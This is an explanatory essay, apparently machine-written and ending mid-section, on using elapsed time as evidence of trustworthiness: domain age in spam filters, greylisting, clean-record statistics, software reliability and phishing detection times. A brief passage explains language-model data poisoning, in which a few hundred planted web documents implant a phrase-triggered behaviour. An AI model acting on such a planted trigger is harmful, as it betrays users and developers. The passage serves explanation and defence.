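# Elapsed time as a trust signal in AI oversight and data curation

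## How the passage of time can carry evidence

People and automated systems often treat a thing as more trustworthy once it has existed for a while. Mail filters treat new web domains as riskier, banks hold payments from new customers, and careful programmers avoid installing software on the day it is released. AI developers make a similar choice when they decide whether to train on text that appeared last week, or how much freedom to give an AI system after some months without an incident. Elapsed time is evidence only because of what happens during it, or because the date rules something out.

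Some mail filters take a domain's age into account. A domain is a name such as example.com, which anyone can rent for a yearly fee and use in web and mail addresses. In 2016 Spamhaus, an organisation that compiles blocklists for mail servers, introduced a list that includes every newly registered domain for 24 hours. Servers can use the list to refuse any message that links to one of these domains. Branagh (2016) justified this approach in *Newly registered domains* on the grounds that legitimate organisations rarely start using a domain immediately after they register it.

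It matters that a domain was registered yesterday because honest and dishonest owners treat new domains differently. Miller (2023) explained in *Best practice for owners of a newly registered domain* that criminals buy hundreds or thousands of domains, use each one until a security firm flags it, and then move on to the next. Honest owners take longer to start using a domain. In *MANTIS* (2025), a study of malicious domains, benign domains first appeared in records of domain lookups about ten days after registration on average, and malicious ones after about two. Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if the thing is good than if it is bad. If an age is equally common among good and bad domains, its ratio is 1 and it is not evidence either way, even if the domain is old.

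An operator can filter on this pattern without knowing what causes it, but whether the pattern will last depends on the cause. There are four quite different possible causes.

### Four routes from time to evidence

The most familiar way is inspection, in which somebody else examines the thing while one party waits. Spamhaus's 24 hours partly give analysts time to find out whether a domain belongs to a phishing or malware campaign before users click on it. *Email Greylisting* (Kucherawy and Crocker, 2012), a technical standard on delaying mail from unknown senders, describes a similar approach. A server puts off mail from a network address it has never seen, on the theory that a spam source will be on a blocklist by the time it tries again.

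Waiting provides evidence only if someone looks, can recognise the fault, and reports it to the waiting party before the wait ends. They also need something to examine, and a spammer who registers a domain and leaves it blank for a day gives analysts very little. A server that delays mail from unknown senders depends on other servers that don't delay it, or on trap addresses set up to catch spam. If every server delayed every unknown sender for the same hour and nobody ran traps, the blocklist would gain no entries during that hour.

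Using a thing can also produce evidence about it, even if nobody inspects it. Miller advises the owner of a new domain to email a small group of likely interested recipients first, and to increase the volume only as the results of each mailing allow. The recipients' reactions provide information that nobody could have learned by examining the domain itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, recommends a similar approach to the effects of AI on mental health, with real-world trials and a cautious, graduated rollout, as in medicine.

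Consequences are informative only if the harm is noticeable, people can trace it to its source, and it appears before the wait is over. If victims of a fraud typically take a month to notice it, a week without complaints is almost as likely for a fraudster as for an honest merchant. Somebody must also suffer the harm before anyone can report it, whereas inspection can find a problem before it hurts anyone. This is the argument for keeping the first mailing or the first trial small.

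Elapsed time can also be evidence when waiting is easy for an honest party but a burden for a dishonest one, because willingness to wait then serves as the test. Greylisting, in its usual form, applies this test to email without anyone having to read a message or complain about it. When a mail server receives a message from an unknown source, it replies with a code that means "temporary failure". An ordinary mail server keeps the message in a queue and tries again later, as the mail standard requires. Much of the software that spammers use has no queue and moves on to the next address, because a spammer earns more from volume than from making sure that any one message arrives. The receiving server accepts the second attempt, which most spam software never makes.

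The length of the wait hardly matters here. Kucherawy and Crocker recommend that servers accept any retry between one minute and 24 hours after the first attempt, and they doubt that a longer minimum helps more. Only a sender with a queue will retry, whether the wait is a minute or an hour. The test works only while dishonest senders find retrying not worth the trouble, and some spam software already retried in 2012.

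Renewal fees create a milder version of the same effect. Miller treats an old domain that has stayed with one owner as a sign of investment, because that owner has at least paid the fee every year. Everyone pays the same fee, but a criminal whose domain became useless in its first week gains nothing by renewing it, unlike a company that expects to use the name for a decade.

The last route involves no waiting. Something can be safe from a threat because it is older than the threat. Physicists have shielded sensitive detectors with steel from ships built before 1945, since steel from the decades after the first nuclear explosions contains traces of fallout. Researchers now use old text in a similar way. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, wanted to estimate how many web pages contain text that a language model wrote or edited. They ran AI-text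 detectors on web crawls from 2019 onwards and used the crawls from before 2022 as a control to measure how often the detectors make mistakes. Hardly any of those earlier pages can contain AI text, so most of what a detector flags there is a false alarm. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, took 7,200 scientific abstracts from 2020–2021 as their sample of human writing and had a language model produce a counterpart to each.

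This reasoning works only for a threat with a known starting date. For text, that date is slightly blurred, because capable language models existed in 2020, though few scientists were using them to write abstracts. A page's date must also be genuine and its content unchanged since then, which is why an archive's own record of when it copied the page is better evidence than the date printed on it. The date protects against only that one threat, so a page from 2019 may still be false or a scam. Waiting longer adds no protection, because the page was as free of ChatGPT's prose in 2023 as it is today.

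This kind of evidence depends on whether a date falls before or after an event, and sometimes the later date is safer. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of how well AI systems recognise who or what wrote a text, tested five detectors on 1,000 American news articles from 10–11 November 2026. All five detectors had been released before then, so none could have been trained on the articles. Older articles would have been weaker evidence because they might have been in the training data.

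Real delays often carry evidence in several ways at once. A day on the Spamhaus list gives analysts time to work. It also takes away a day of use, which is a serious loss to someone whose domain will last a week and a trivial one to a company that has not finished its website.

### Age and waiting periods

A decision can use elapsed time as either an age or a waiting period. Age is the time since somebody created or first saw a thing, and whoever is deciding looks it up. A waiting period is a delay that somebody imposes before accepting, using or rewarding the thing. For example, a filter uses age when it raises a message's spam score for containing a new domain, while a server imposes a waiting period when it refuses all mail containing that domain until the next day. According to Spam Resource (2023), a blog on mail delivery, the large mail providers likely do something similar to the second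 by temporarily rejecting some or all mail from new domains while they wait to see what reputation develops.

Checking an item's age adds no delay, because the time has already passed, whereas a waiting period delays everyone, including the honest majority. Kucherawy and Crocker mention legitimate mail servers that do not retry for an hour or more, and others that break the mail standard and never retry, so greylisting loses their messages. But whoever imposes a waiting period has some control over what happens during it, and can order a scan or let a few people try the item first. Someone who checks an item's age has no control over what happened in the time that has passed.

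Either test changes people's behaviour once they know about it. Spam Resource suggests that marketers wait until a new domain is at least 30 days old before sending mail from it. This is sensible advice, but spammers can follow it too by planning a month ahead. A patient attacker is an adversary who passes such a test by behaving well until it is over or by buying something old. If enough spammers become patient, month-old domains will be as common among them as among honest senders, and the likelihood ratio will drift towards 1.

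Age is also an imperfect guide to trust because a name keeps its age when someone else takes control of it. About a third of the domains in the phishing data of *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) were legitimate ones that attackers had taken over. (Phishing is the use of fake messages and websites to steal passwords or money.) Spamhaus' *DNS Blocklists (DNSBLs) for content filtering* (2022) describes a separate list for domains with a history of abuse, including those hijacked from innocent owners. As a partial remedy in greylisting, Kucherawy and Crocker recommend that a server delete its record of an address after a period without traffic, by default at least a week, so that an address that has changed hands must pass the test again.

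### Calendar time and exposure

Suppose a programmer saves a finished program to a disk and leaves the disk on a shelf for ten years. Nobody runs the program or reads its code, so nobody can have found a fault in it or suffered from one. A dishonest author could leave a program on a shelf as easily as an honest one. The date may prove that the program is older than some threat, but it proved that on the first day as well. The ten years on the shelf have therefore done nothing to verify the program. A program released on Monday and used by a million people by Friday has far more evidence behind it.

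The relevant measure is exposure, meaning how often people have used and checked something. For example, Spamhaus' 24-hour domain list, as defined in its *Premium Feeds*, includes previously dormant domains as well as recently registered ones, so years of disuse don't count in a domain's favor.

Waiting can help, however, because tools improve while the disk sits on the shelf. A virus scanner ten years from now may detect malicious code that today's scanner misses. In that case, scanning later is better than scanning now, although the evidence still comes from the scan.

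Exposure can also mislead if the checks cannot detect the fault in question. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a programme to secure widely used software, describes flaws found by its AI model Claude Mythos Preview. One had been in FFmpeg, a common program for handling video, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had reached five million times without catching it. Those tests were excellent evidence that the line was free of the kinds of fault the tools could detect, but almost no evidence about whether it contained a flaw of this kind.

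A second flaw found by Anthropic's model was 27 years old and came from OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The best-known research on whether software improves with age also studied OpenBSD. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter followed its reported vulnerabilities over seven and a half years and concluded that its security was improving. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the period to 1998–2020 and reached the same conclusion. OpenBSD's developers are known for auditing their code, so the improvement should not be credited to time alone. *The security of OpenBSD*, an article on the same question, examines whether effort applied over time leaves software with fewer vulnerabilities. Both studies also counted only the vulnerabilities that people reported. The flaw that Anthropic's model found dates from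 about 1999, so it was present for nearly all of the 1998–2020 period but was not counted.

A clean record is a period of observation in which nobody found a fault. Faults may still have been present, and how likely they were to be missed depends on how good the observers were. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software rose by over 1000 percent after the latest AI models became available. Most of those flaws had presumably been there for years, so the software's long clean record was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

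### Terms from machine learning

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers tune a very large set of adjustable numbers until the program predicts a huge collection of examples well. These examples are the training data, and Visokay and colleagues note that the web is their largest source. Data poisoning means planting content in a training set to change what the trained model does. An attacker might publish pages where a developer's software will collect them, and a few hundred documents can be enough to implant a behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. A developer who collects pages on the day they appear is in much the same position as the mail server dealing with a domain registered yesterday, because nobody has had time to read the pages and object.

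Developers usually go on to train the model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and the training program gives the attempt a number called the reward, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, given at the end of the game. The blunder that decided the game may have come perhaps thirty moves earlier, so the training method has to work out which move caused the loss. Giving a reward after every move avoids this problem but relies on somebody's estimate of how the game will go.

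Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using a reward based on people's ratings. Typically, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Since people cannot rate millions of answers, developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices and use its predictions as the reward. Raters usually decide within minutes, before anyone knows whether medical advice will help or code will still work next year, so their ratings are partly forecasts.

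An AI agent is a language model with access to tools that let it run programs, send messages or spend money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* identifies this ability to act directly on the systems around it as the important difference from earlier generative models. An agent's time in service can be weak evidence that it is safe. In six months it could have taken ten actions or ten million, and perhaps none of them offered an opportunity to do harm that somebody would have noticed. The developer may also have replaced the model inside the agent and kept the agent's name, in which case the older part of its record describes a different system.

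## How much a clean record proves, and when to stop waiting

A clean record is evidence of quality only if a bad item would probably have lost it by now. Suppose someone holds a new item, such as a program or a payment, and watches for an alarm, meaning any report that the item is bad. Let S_good(t) be the chance that a good item gets through t days without an alarm, and S_bad(t) the same chance for a bad one. If no alarm has come by day t, Bayes' theorem gives

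odds of good after t days = prior odds × S_good(t) / S_bad(t)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio of the silence. If 1% of arriving items are bad, the prior odds are 99 to 1.

In the simplest model, people discover bad items at a constant rate r and raise no false alarms, so S_good stays at 1. The chance that a bad item is still undiscovered on day t is S_bad(t) = exp(−rt), so the likelihood ratio is exp(rt). If r is 0.5 a day, discovery takes two days on average. Two silent days then multiply the odds by 2.7, from 99 to about 269, and ten silent days multiply the original odds by 148.

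If nobody looks, r is zero, so S_bad and the ratio both stay at 1 however long the wait lasts. The ratio also stays at 1 if people look hard but the bad item hasn't done anything bad yet. When a malicious program stays inactive for its first three days, a clean record over those days provides no evidence, and the evidence starts to build on the fourth. False alarms weaken the evidence too. If good items set off alarms at rate f, the ratio is exp((r − f)t), which is 1 when alarms are as common for good items as for bad ones.

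If the rate varies from day to day, rt becomes the sum of the daily rates, so days of heavy exposure count for more than quiet ones.

### The best length of wait

Let each day of delay cost c, let p be the share of items that are bad, and let L be the loss from accepting a bad one. If discovery during the wait prevents the whole loss, the expected cost per item is

C(t) = ct + pL exp(−rt)

The first term grows steadily while the second shrinks, quickly at first and then slowly. At time t, further waiting saves an expected rpL exp(−rt) per day. It's worth going on until that saving has dropped to c, which happens at

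t∗ = ln(pLr/c) / r

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula holds when pLr exceeds c. Otherwise even the first day costs more than it saves, and the best wait is zero.

If p = 1% and L = 100,000 dollars, accepting every item immediately costs an expected 1,000 dollars per item. If r = 0.5 a day and c = 50 dollars a day, pLr is 500 dollars a day, ten times c, so the best wait is ln(10)/0.5, or about 4.6 days. By then people have discovered nine in ten of the bad items. The delay has cost about 230 dollars per item and the remaining expected loss is 100 dollars, for a total of about 330 dollars. Nearly all the delay falls on good items, because 99 of every 100 items are good.

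In this example, raising the loss tenfold, from 100,000 dollars to a million, would only double the best wait, to 9.2 days. As detection slows, the best wait lengthens to a peak of about 7.4 days at a rate of 0.14 a day. Below that rate it gets shorter again, and at 0.05 a day or less it is zero, because a day of waiting catches too little to justify its cost. Better detection helps much more than waiting longer here. At a rate of 5 a day, the best wait is under a day and the total cost is about 56 dollars.

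An initial period of inactivity abruptly changes how long it's best to wait. If every bad item does nothing for three days, the best plan is to wait 7.6 days, at a cost of 480 dollars. If they all do nothing for 14 days, waiting them out costs 1,030 dollars, so it's cheaper not to wait. An attacker who knows the length of the wait can choose a period of inactivity that outlasts it.

So far we have assumed that every bad item eventually sets off an alarm. Suppose instead that 10% never do. Then S_bad(t) = 0.1 + 0.9 exp(−rt), and the best wait falls slightly to ln(9)/0.5, or about 4.4 days. The cost rises to about 420 dollars: 220 for the delay, 100 for detectable items that nobody has discovered yet, and 100 for undetectable ones.

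| Clean days | Odds of good, all detectable | Cost (dollars) | Odds of good, 10% undetectable | Cost (dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99 | 1,000 | 99 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 269 | 468 | 230 | 531 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 332 | 570 | 424 |
| 10 | 14,700 | 507 | 930 | 606 |
| 20 | 2.2 million | 1,000 | 990 | 1,100 |

Waiting longer can't remove the last 100 dollars, even if waiting is free. Likewise, the odds can't exceed 990 to 1, because silence can multiply them by at most ten. Getting past either limit requires a different kind of check.

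An operator can't learn the size of the undetectable share from a list of past discoveries. In both versions of the example, the bad items that people discover take two days on average to find, so the lists would look the same. An operator who assumed the list was complete would conclude that a ten-day wait leaves odds of 14,700 to 1, when the true odds are 930 to 1. What counts as undetectable also depends on the tools available at the time, as the 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg illustrates.

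### Survivors and the Lindy effect

In the version with undetectable items, the alarm rate among bad items that are still undiscovered starts at 0.45 a day and drops to about 0.03 by day ten. The rate drops because the easily caught items have gone, not because any item has changed, and 94% of the bad items that remain are undetectable. A plot of alarms against age would make items look safer as they get older. That is partly right, since the share of bad items among the survivors falls from 1% to about 0.1%, but the share then levels off while the alarm rate keeps falling towards zero.

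*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a program as starting with many faults, each of which shows up at its own rate. The frequent ones appear first and programmers fix them, leaving the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In tests of a command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

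When failure rates vary widely between items, survivors can show the Lindy effect, in which expected remaining life is proportional to age. It is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians theorised that a show that had run for two weeks would last another two weeks, and one that had run for two years would last another two years. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of extraterrestrial technology might last, derives the distribution this implies. If a thing of age L can expect a further aL years, the chance of lasting beyond L falls as a power of L, with exponent −(1 + 1/a). The risk of ending in the next short interval is then (1 + 1/a)/L per year, so a thing twice as old faces half the risk.

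This inference fails for anything that wears out. Richmond and Roehner report in *Predictive implications of Gompertz's law* (2015) that human death rates double about every ten years after the age of 35, and that this continues past 100. A 90-year-old has lived much longer than a 40-year-old but can expect many fewer remaining years. The inference also fails when all the items face the same constant risk, as atoms of one radioactive isotope do, because survival doesn't separate durable items from fragile ones.

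Even where the Lindy effect holds, it only predicts how long something will last, and things can last for bad reasons. An undetectable fraud will outlast almost every detectable one. Its long survival is good evidence that it will last another year and keep harming its victims.

### The rule of three

Even if nobody knows the detection rate or the share of bad items, a clean record gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose a system fails with probability q on each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ, which equals 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. So if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, a result called the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would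 occur less than 5% of the time.

Drug researchers use the rule to plan safety studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, had a target of 1,250 patients. If none of them had a liver problem, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. But a record can include problems that the thing being tested did not cause. The researchers expected about 16 liver problems among that many patients even without the drug, so they added comparison groups who had not taken it.

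The opposite error is to treat zero reports as zero events. When reviewers read that a treatment had no serious side effects, the methods paper *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients, and for how long. The upper limit is not an estimate either. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that applying the rule to side effects nobody saw in the trials can make them seem more frequent than they are.

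For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, give the example of a safety system that handles 4,602 demands (occasions on which it has to act) without failing, which supports a failure rate below one in 1,000. The calculation assumes that the testers notice every failure, that the test demands are as varied as real ones and in the same proportions, and that the trials are independent. A thousand runs on almost identical inputs may provide little more evidence than one run. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study the claims that an assessor can still defend when tests are correlated.

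### Why clean operation cannot show very high reliability

The rule of three makes modest claims easy to support and ambitious ones very hard. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. To support the requirement by the rule of three, testers would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

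Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, because it gives the probability of the event that people care about, which is the next failure. They assume a constant but unknown failure rate, and describe an observer's initial beliefs about it with two numbers, a and b. After t₀ clean hours, the chance of at least t more is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

For an observer who starts with a particular form of complete ignorance, this reduces to t₀/(t₀ + t). The system then has an even chance of running for as long again as it already has, which is the Lindy pattern with the median in place of the mean. This observer would have to watch a billion clean hours before giving the system even odds of surviving another billion. After 1,000 clean hours, the system's chance of lasting a million more would be about 0.1%.

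An observer with stronger initial beliefs can reach a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion comes mostly from the beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini looked for beliefs that would let someone conclude, after 1,000 clean hours, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their solutions, the observer must give it a 45.8% chance before the test begins. In another, the observer must start at 49.9%, so the test adds almost nothing.

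A developer's track record doesn't supply the missing evidence either. If a method of writing software has succeeded on n projects out of n, and the observer started with no knowledge of its success rate, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, which is a good reason to hire the same team again but far from enough for an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini add that this figure is probably optimistic, since a new project is never quite like the old ones.

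Faster computers have helped somewhat. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the argument and wrote that engineers could now run very long tests in simulation. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment would detect a failure, rather than whether the test is long enough. They also complained that other writers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had never proposed one, and the limit depends on the system and on what evidence is practical to collect.

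Records can omit details that an assessor needs. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that can either allow a manoeuvre or intervene. A log may count the monitor's mistakes without distinguishing needless interventions from missed dangers. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. When the monitor brakes, a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

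One practical response is to require less reliability from the software. Bishop and colleagues recount the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Its software-based protection system was supposed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Realistic testing later supported the one-in-1,000 figure with high confidence.

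### Conservative Bayesian replies

When there are no failures, a Bayesian conclusion depends heavily on the initial beliefs, which people are poor at stating. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, note that people known to judge probabilities well, such as weather forecasters and bookmakers, make predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right. Experts in critical software have seen few products and almost never learn a product's true failure rate.

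Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from these experts. The expert states one or two beliefs, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this level", and the method finds the complete set of beliefs that fits the statement and leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. That conclusion is at least as pessimistic as the one the expert's own full beliefs would have led to.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. By the classical method, the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a fatality. Suppose the developer was aiming for a car 100 times safer than a human driver. An assessor who is 90% sure before any road testing that the developer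 succeeded needs 69 million fatality-free miles, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

These figures follow from the odds formula at the start of this section. The worst case is a car that misses the goal by being only slightly worse than a human driver, because ruling out such a car takes the most clean miles. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car meets the goal starts at odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to multiply the odds by only 2.1, compared with 171 for an assessor who starts at 1 to 9.

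A stated belief also limits what clean operation can prove. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. Before any operation, a conservative estimate of the chance that the system fails on the next demand is about 1%, because the expert leaves a 1% chance that the system is worse than that, and it might then fail every time. The estimate falls to 0.057% after 50 clean demands and 0.0504% after 1,000. It never goes below 0.05%, or one in 2,000, because the expert has given no reason to believe the system is any better than that. Zhao and colleagues found the same limit for cars.

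The limit disappears if the expert gives some probability, however small, to the system having no relevant faults. This is a reasonable belief about a simple program that somebody has checked thoroughly, and Strigini and Povyakalo built their method on it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a safety system in a car model has no faults. If the whole fleet then runs for a year without a failure, the chance of another clean year for a fleet of the same size is above 80%, even under the worst assumption about how often a faulty system fails. As the horizon lengthens, this worst-case figure falls back toward 50%, because a year of operation can't rule out a fault that appears once in a thousand years.

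They also warn that a pessimistic assumption can lead to an optimistic conclusion. Someone who assumes that a faulty system fails almost every time will treat a single success as near proof that the system has no faults. Similarly, assuming in the waiting formula that bad items show problems quickly sounds strict, but it makes each day without a problem look more reassuring than it is.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use the idea to explain how regulators can certify an airliner after perhaps 1,000 test flights when the type may go on to make 100 million. At first, the regulators need confidence only in the next six months of flights, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports another six months with a larger fleet, and so on. This resembles the small first mailing from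 a new domain, except that somebody works out how much each stage justifies.

These methods rely on a justified belief that they can't supply. The figure of 69 million miles depends on an assessor being right to be 90% sure of something nobody has yet observed on a road. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where thorough assessments made before operation were badly wrong. The conservative methods therefore soften the 1993 conclusion without overturning it. They can reduce the amount of clean operation a claim requires, but only if the rest of the evidence is already strong.

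### The assumption of unchanged conditions

All of these calculations assume that the system and the demands on it will stay as they were during the record, and that someone will keep looking for failures. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability depends on the environment as well as the product, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Engineers often rely on older records anyway. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) examines the arguments for doing so, which go by names like "proven in use".

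Zhao and colleagues calculated how far a clean record in one setting supports a safety claim in another. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million clean miles needed to support a claim about its safety in one city, and its maker wants to make the same claim about a second. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, no further miles are needed. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs about 19 million more. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the first city required. Miles in the first city are no evidence against the 20% possibility that the second is worse, so only miles in the second can rule it out. The assessor also began with a strong belief about the car's safety in the first city, but for the second has only a belief about how the two cities compare. The same figures apply if the car stays in the first city and its maker installs a new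 version of the software.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, worked through a milder change, in which a self-driving car stays in one city and the season changes from winter to summer. Their assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, because fewer of the driving situations are difficult (9% instead of 14%). Even so, 1,000 clean situations in winter replace only about 120 in summer. More winter driving would add little, because it wouldn't remove the doubt about how the two seasons compare. The ratio of about eight to one depends on the beliefs they chose, and it applies to a car whose software hasn't changed, since they leave software updates and other changes to the system itself to future work.

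## Domain age and account age in spam and phishing filters

The waiting formula requires a discovery rate, which most people who impose a wait have to guess. Researchers can measure it for internet domains because registries record when each domain was created and security companies publish the bad ones they catch. Subtracting a bad domain's creation date from the date it was caught gives its age at discovery. The results range from hours to months, depending on which domains the researchers start from and which two dates they use.

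### How filters read a domain's age

The obvious source for a domain's age is its registration record. Registrars, the companies that sell domains, and registries, the organisations that run endings such as .com, publish a creation date that anyone can look up through WHOIS or its successor, RDAP. The records have gaps, partly because of European privacy law. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* covers 690,502 phishing domains, but WHOIS and RDAP supplied creation dates for only 62% of them. Registries' daily lists of active domains and other archives raised the figure to 76%. A filter that uses registration age therefore needs a rule for domains with no date.

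The alternative is to record when somebody first used the domain. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a domain into the network address that computers need, and companies log these lookups in records known as passive DNS. In *The modality of mortality in domain names*, Foremski and Vixie (2018) describe the system run by their employer, Farsight Security. Its sensors around the world record lookups, and it sends an alert whenever a lookup is for a domain not yet in the company's historical database.

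A domain's age since registration can differ widely from its age since first sighting. A domain registered a year ago and never used is a year old by the first measure but new by the second. If a domain expires and someone else registers it, its creation date resets, but its date of first sighting does not.

Spamhaus uses both measures of elapsed time for its 24-hour list. Its *Domain Reputation Update* (2026) stresses that a new domain is not bad in itself. But when a criminal buys a domain and uses it immediately, there is no history to check, and nobody learns of the domain until the attack.

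Security companies can also use a domain's age to schedule inspections. *Not What It Used To Be*, by Szurdi, Ramesh and colleagues, reports that Palo Alto Networks crawls and classifies new domains one, three, seven and 32 days after registration. A domain with a good classification on day 33 has therefore passed four checks.

### Greylisting

Greylisting, the forced retry for mail from unknown senders, needs no record of age. Evan Harris, who proposed it in 2003, had the receiving server record the network address of the sending machine, the sender's mail address and the recipient's mail address. If the combination was new, the server accepted the message only on a retry at least an hour later. It then remembered the combination for 36 days so that a monthly newsletter would have to pass the test only once.

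The retry itself is the test, so all the evidence comes at once. If, for example, 98% of legitimate senders retry and 10% of spam senders do, a retry multiplies the odds that the sender is legitimate by 9.8. A domain's clean record instead adds a little evidence with each further day.

Harris also hoped that blocklists would list the spammer during the hour, and Foremski and Vixie's data partly support this. When blocklists listed a new domain in its first week, they usually did so within an hour of the first sighting. A server that holds a message for an hour and then checks its domains against a blocklist should catch many that it would have missed on arrival. This benefit, unlike that of the retry test, depends on the length of the delay, and a one-minute delay would provide almost none of it.

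The delay from greylisting normally affects only the first message between two parties, but a login code that expires in ten minutes may arrive too late to use. Large mail providers may retry from another machine, which makes the retry look like a new first attempt. Servers can avoid this by matching a block of neighbouring addresses instead of a single one. Greylisting does not stop spam from a hijacked account at a real mail provider, because the provider's servers retry as usual.

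### How old malicious domains are when someone detects them

In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) collected 1.52 million domains that first appeared between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and web addresses with many security companies' scanners. They included only domains that at least five scanners had flagged. They then tried to separate domains that attackers had registered from legitimate ones that attackers had broken into, classing a domain as compromised if it was among the 500,000 most popular or was at least three years old when VirusTotal first recorded it. They counted the remaining 1.36 million (89%) as attacker-created, and about 1.16 million of these had a usable creation date.

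These attacker-created domains had a median age of 60 days at first detection. VirusTotal recorded 7.4% of them within a day of registration and 29.9% within a week, but 10% took more than 403 days.

If a filter had blocked every domain for its first seven days, about 346,000 of the 1.16 million would have been detected before the block ended, and the other 812,000 would still have been undetected. A 60-day block would have covered half, about 579,000. Coverage would have grown by more than four percentage points a day during the first week, but by only about 0.4 a day over the next 53 days. Covering nine in ten would have taken over 13 months.

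A mixture of easy and hard cases produces this pattern. If every domain had faced the same constant discovery rate, with a median of 60 days, only 8% would have been discovered in the first week, about a quarter of the real figure. Under the waiting formula, the first week of blocking is worth far more than any later week.

These coverage figures, though, are based on when VirusTotal first recorded a domain, which is usually after an attacker has started using it. A domain first recorded on day 60 may have been sending phishing messages since day three, and a seven-day block would then have stopped four or five days of them. So 29.9% probably understates how many domains the block would have affected. It could still overstate the harm prevented, because an attacker whose domain survives the first week can keep using it afterwards.

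The three-year rule is a more awkward limit, because it puts every domain aged three years or more in the other group, even if an attacker created it. Mashood and Nabeel acknowledge that this may hide domains that attackers aged on purpose. If those roughly 159,000 domains go back into the count, the seven-day block covers about 26% and the 60-day block about 44%. The rule can also make the opposite mistake, since it counts a hacked two-year-old legitimate site as attacker-created unless the site was very popular.

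*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* avoids most of this circularity because it sorts phishing domains mainly by their names. It counts a domain as malicious if the name contains or imitates a brand, looks like a random string, or was registered in a batch of similar names. Even without age in the definition, malicious domains were younger when detected, at a median of 16.3 days after registration, compared with 86 days for the rest, which the study calls compromised.

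However, 86 days is suspiciously low for a group that should consist of established websites. Interisle (2026), a consulting firm that studies domain abuse, treats any domain that reaches a blocklist within 90 days of registration as malicious, on the grounds that such domains are usually too new to have been hacked. By that rule, at least half of the domains the study classed as compromised were malicious.

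The median also differed by target. It was 1.4 days for domains imitating the US Postal Service and 440 days for those imitating Microsoft, so a single discovery rate for all phishing domains would not describe either group accurately.

### Why the phishing figures look so much faster

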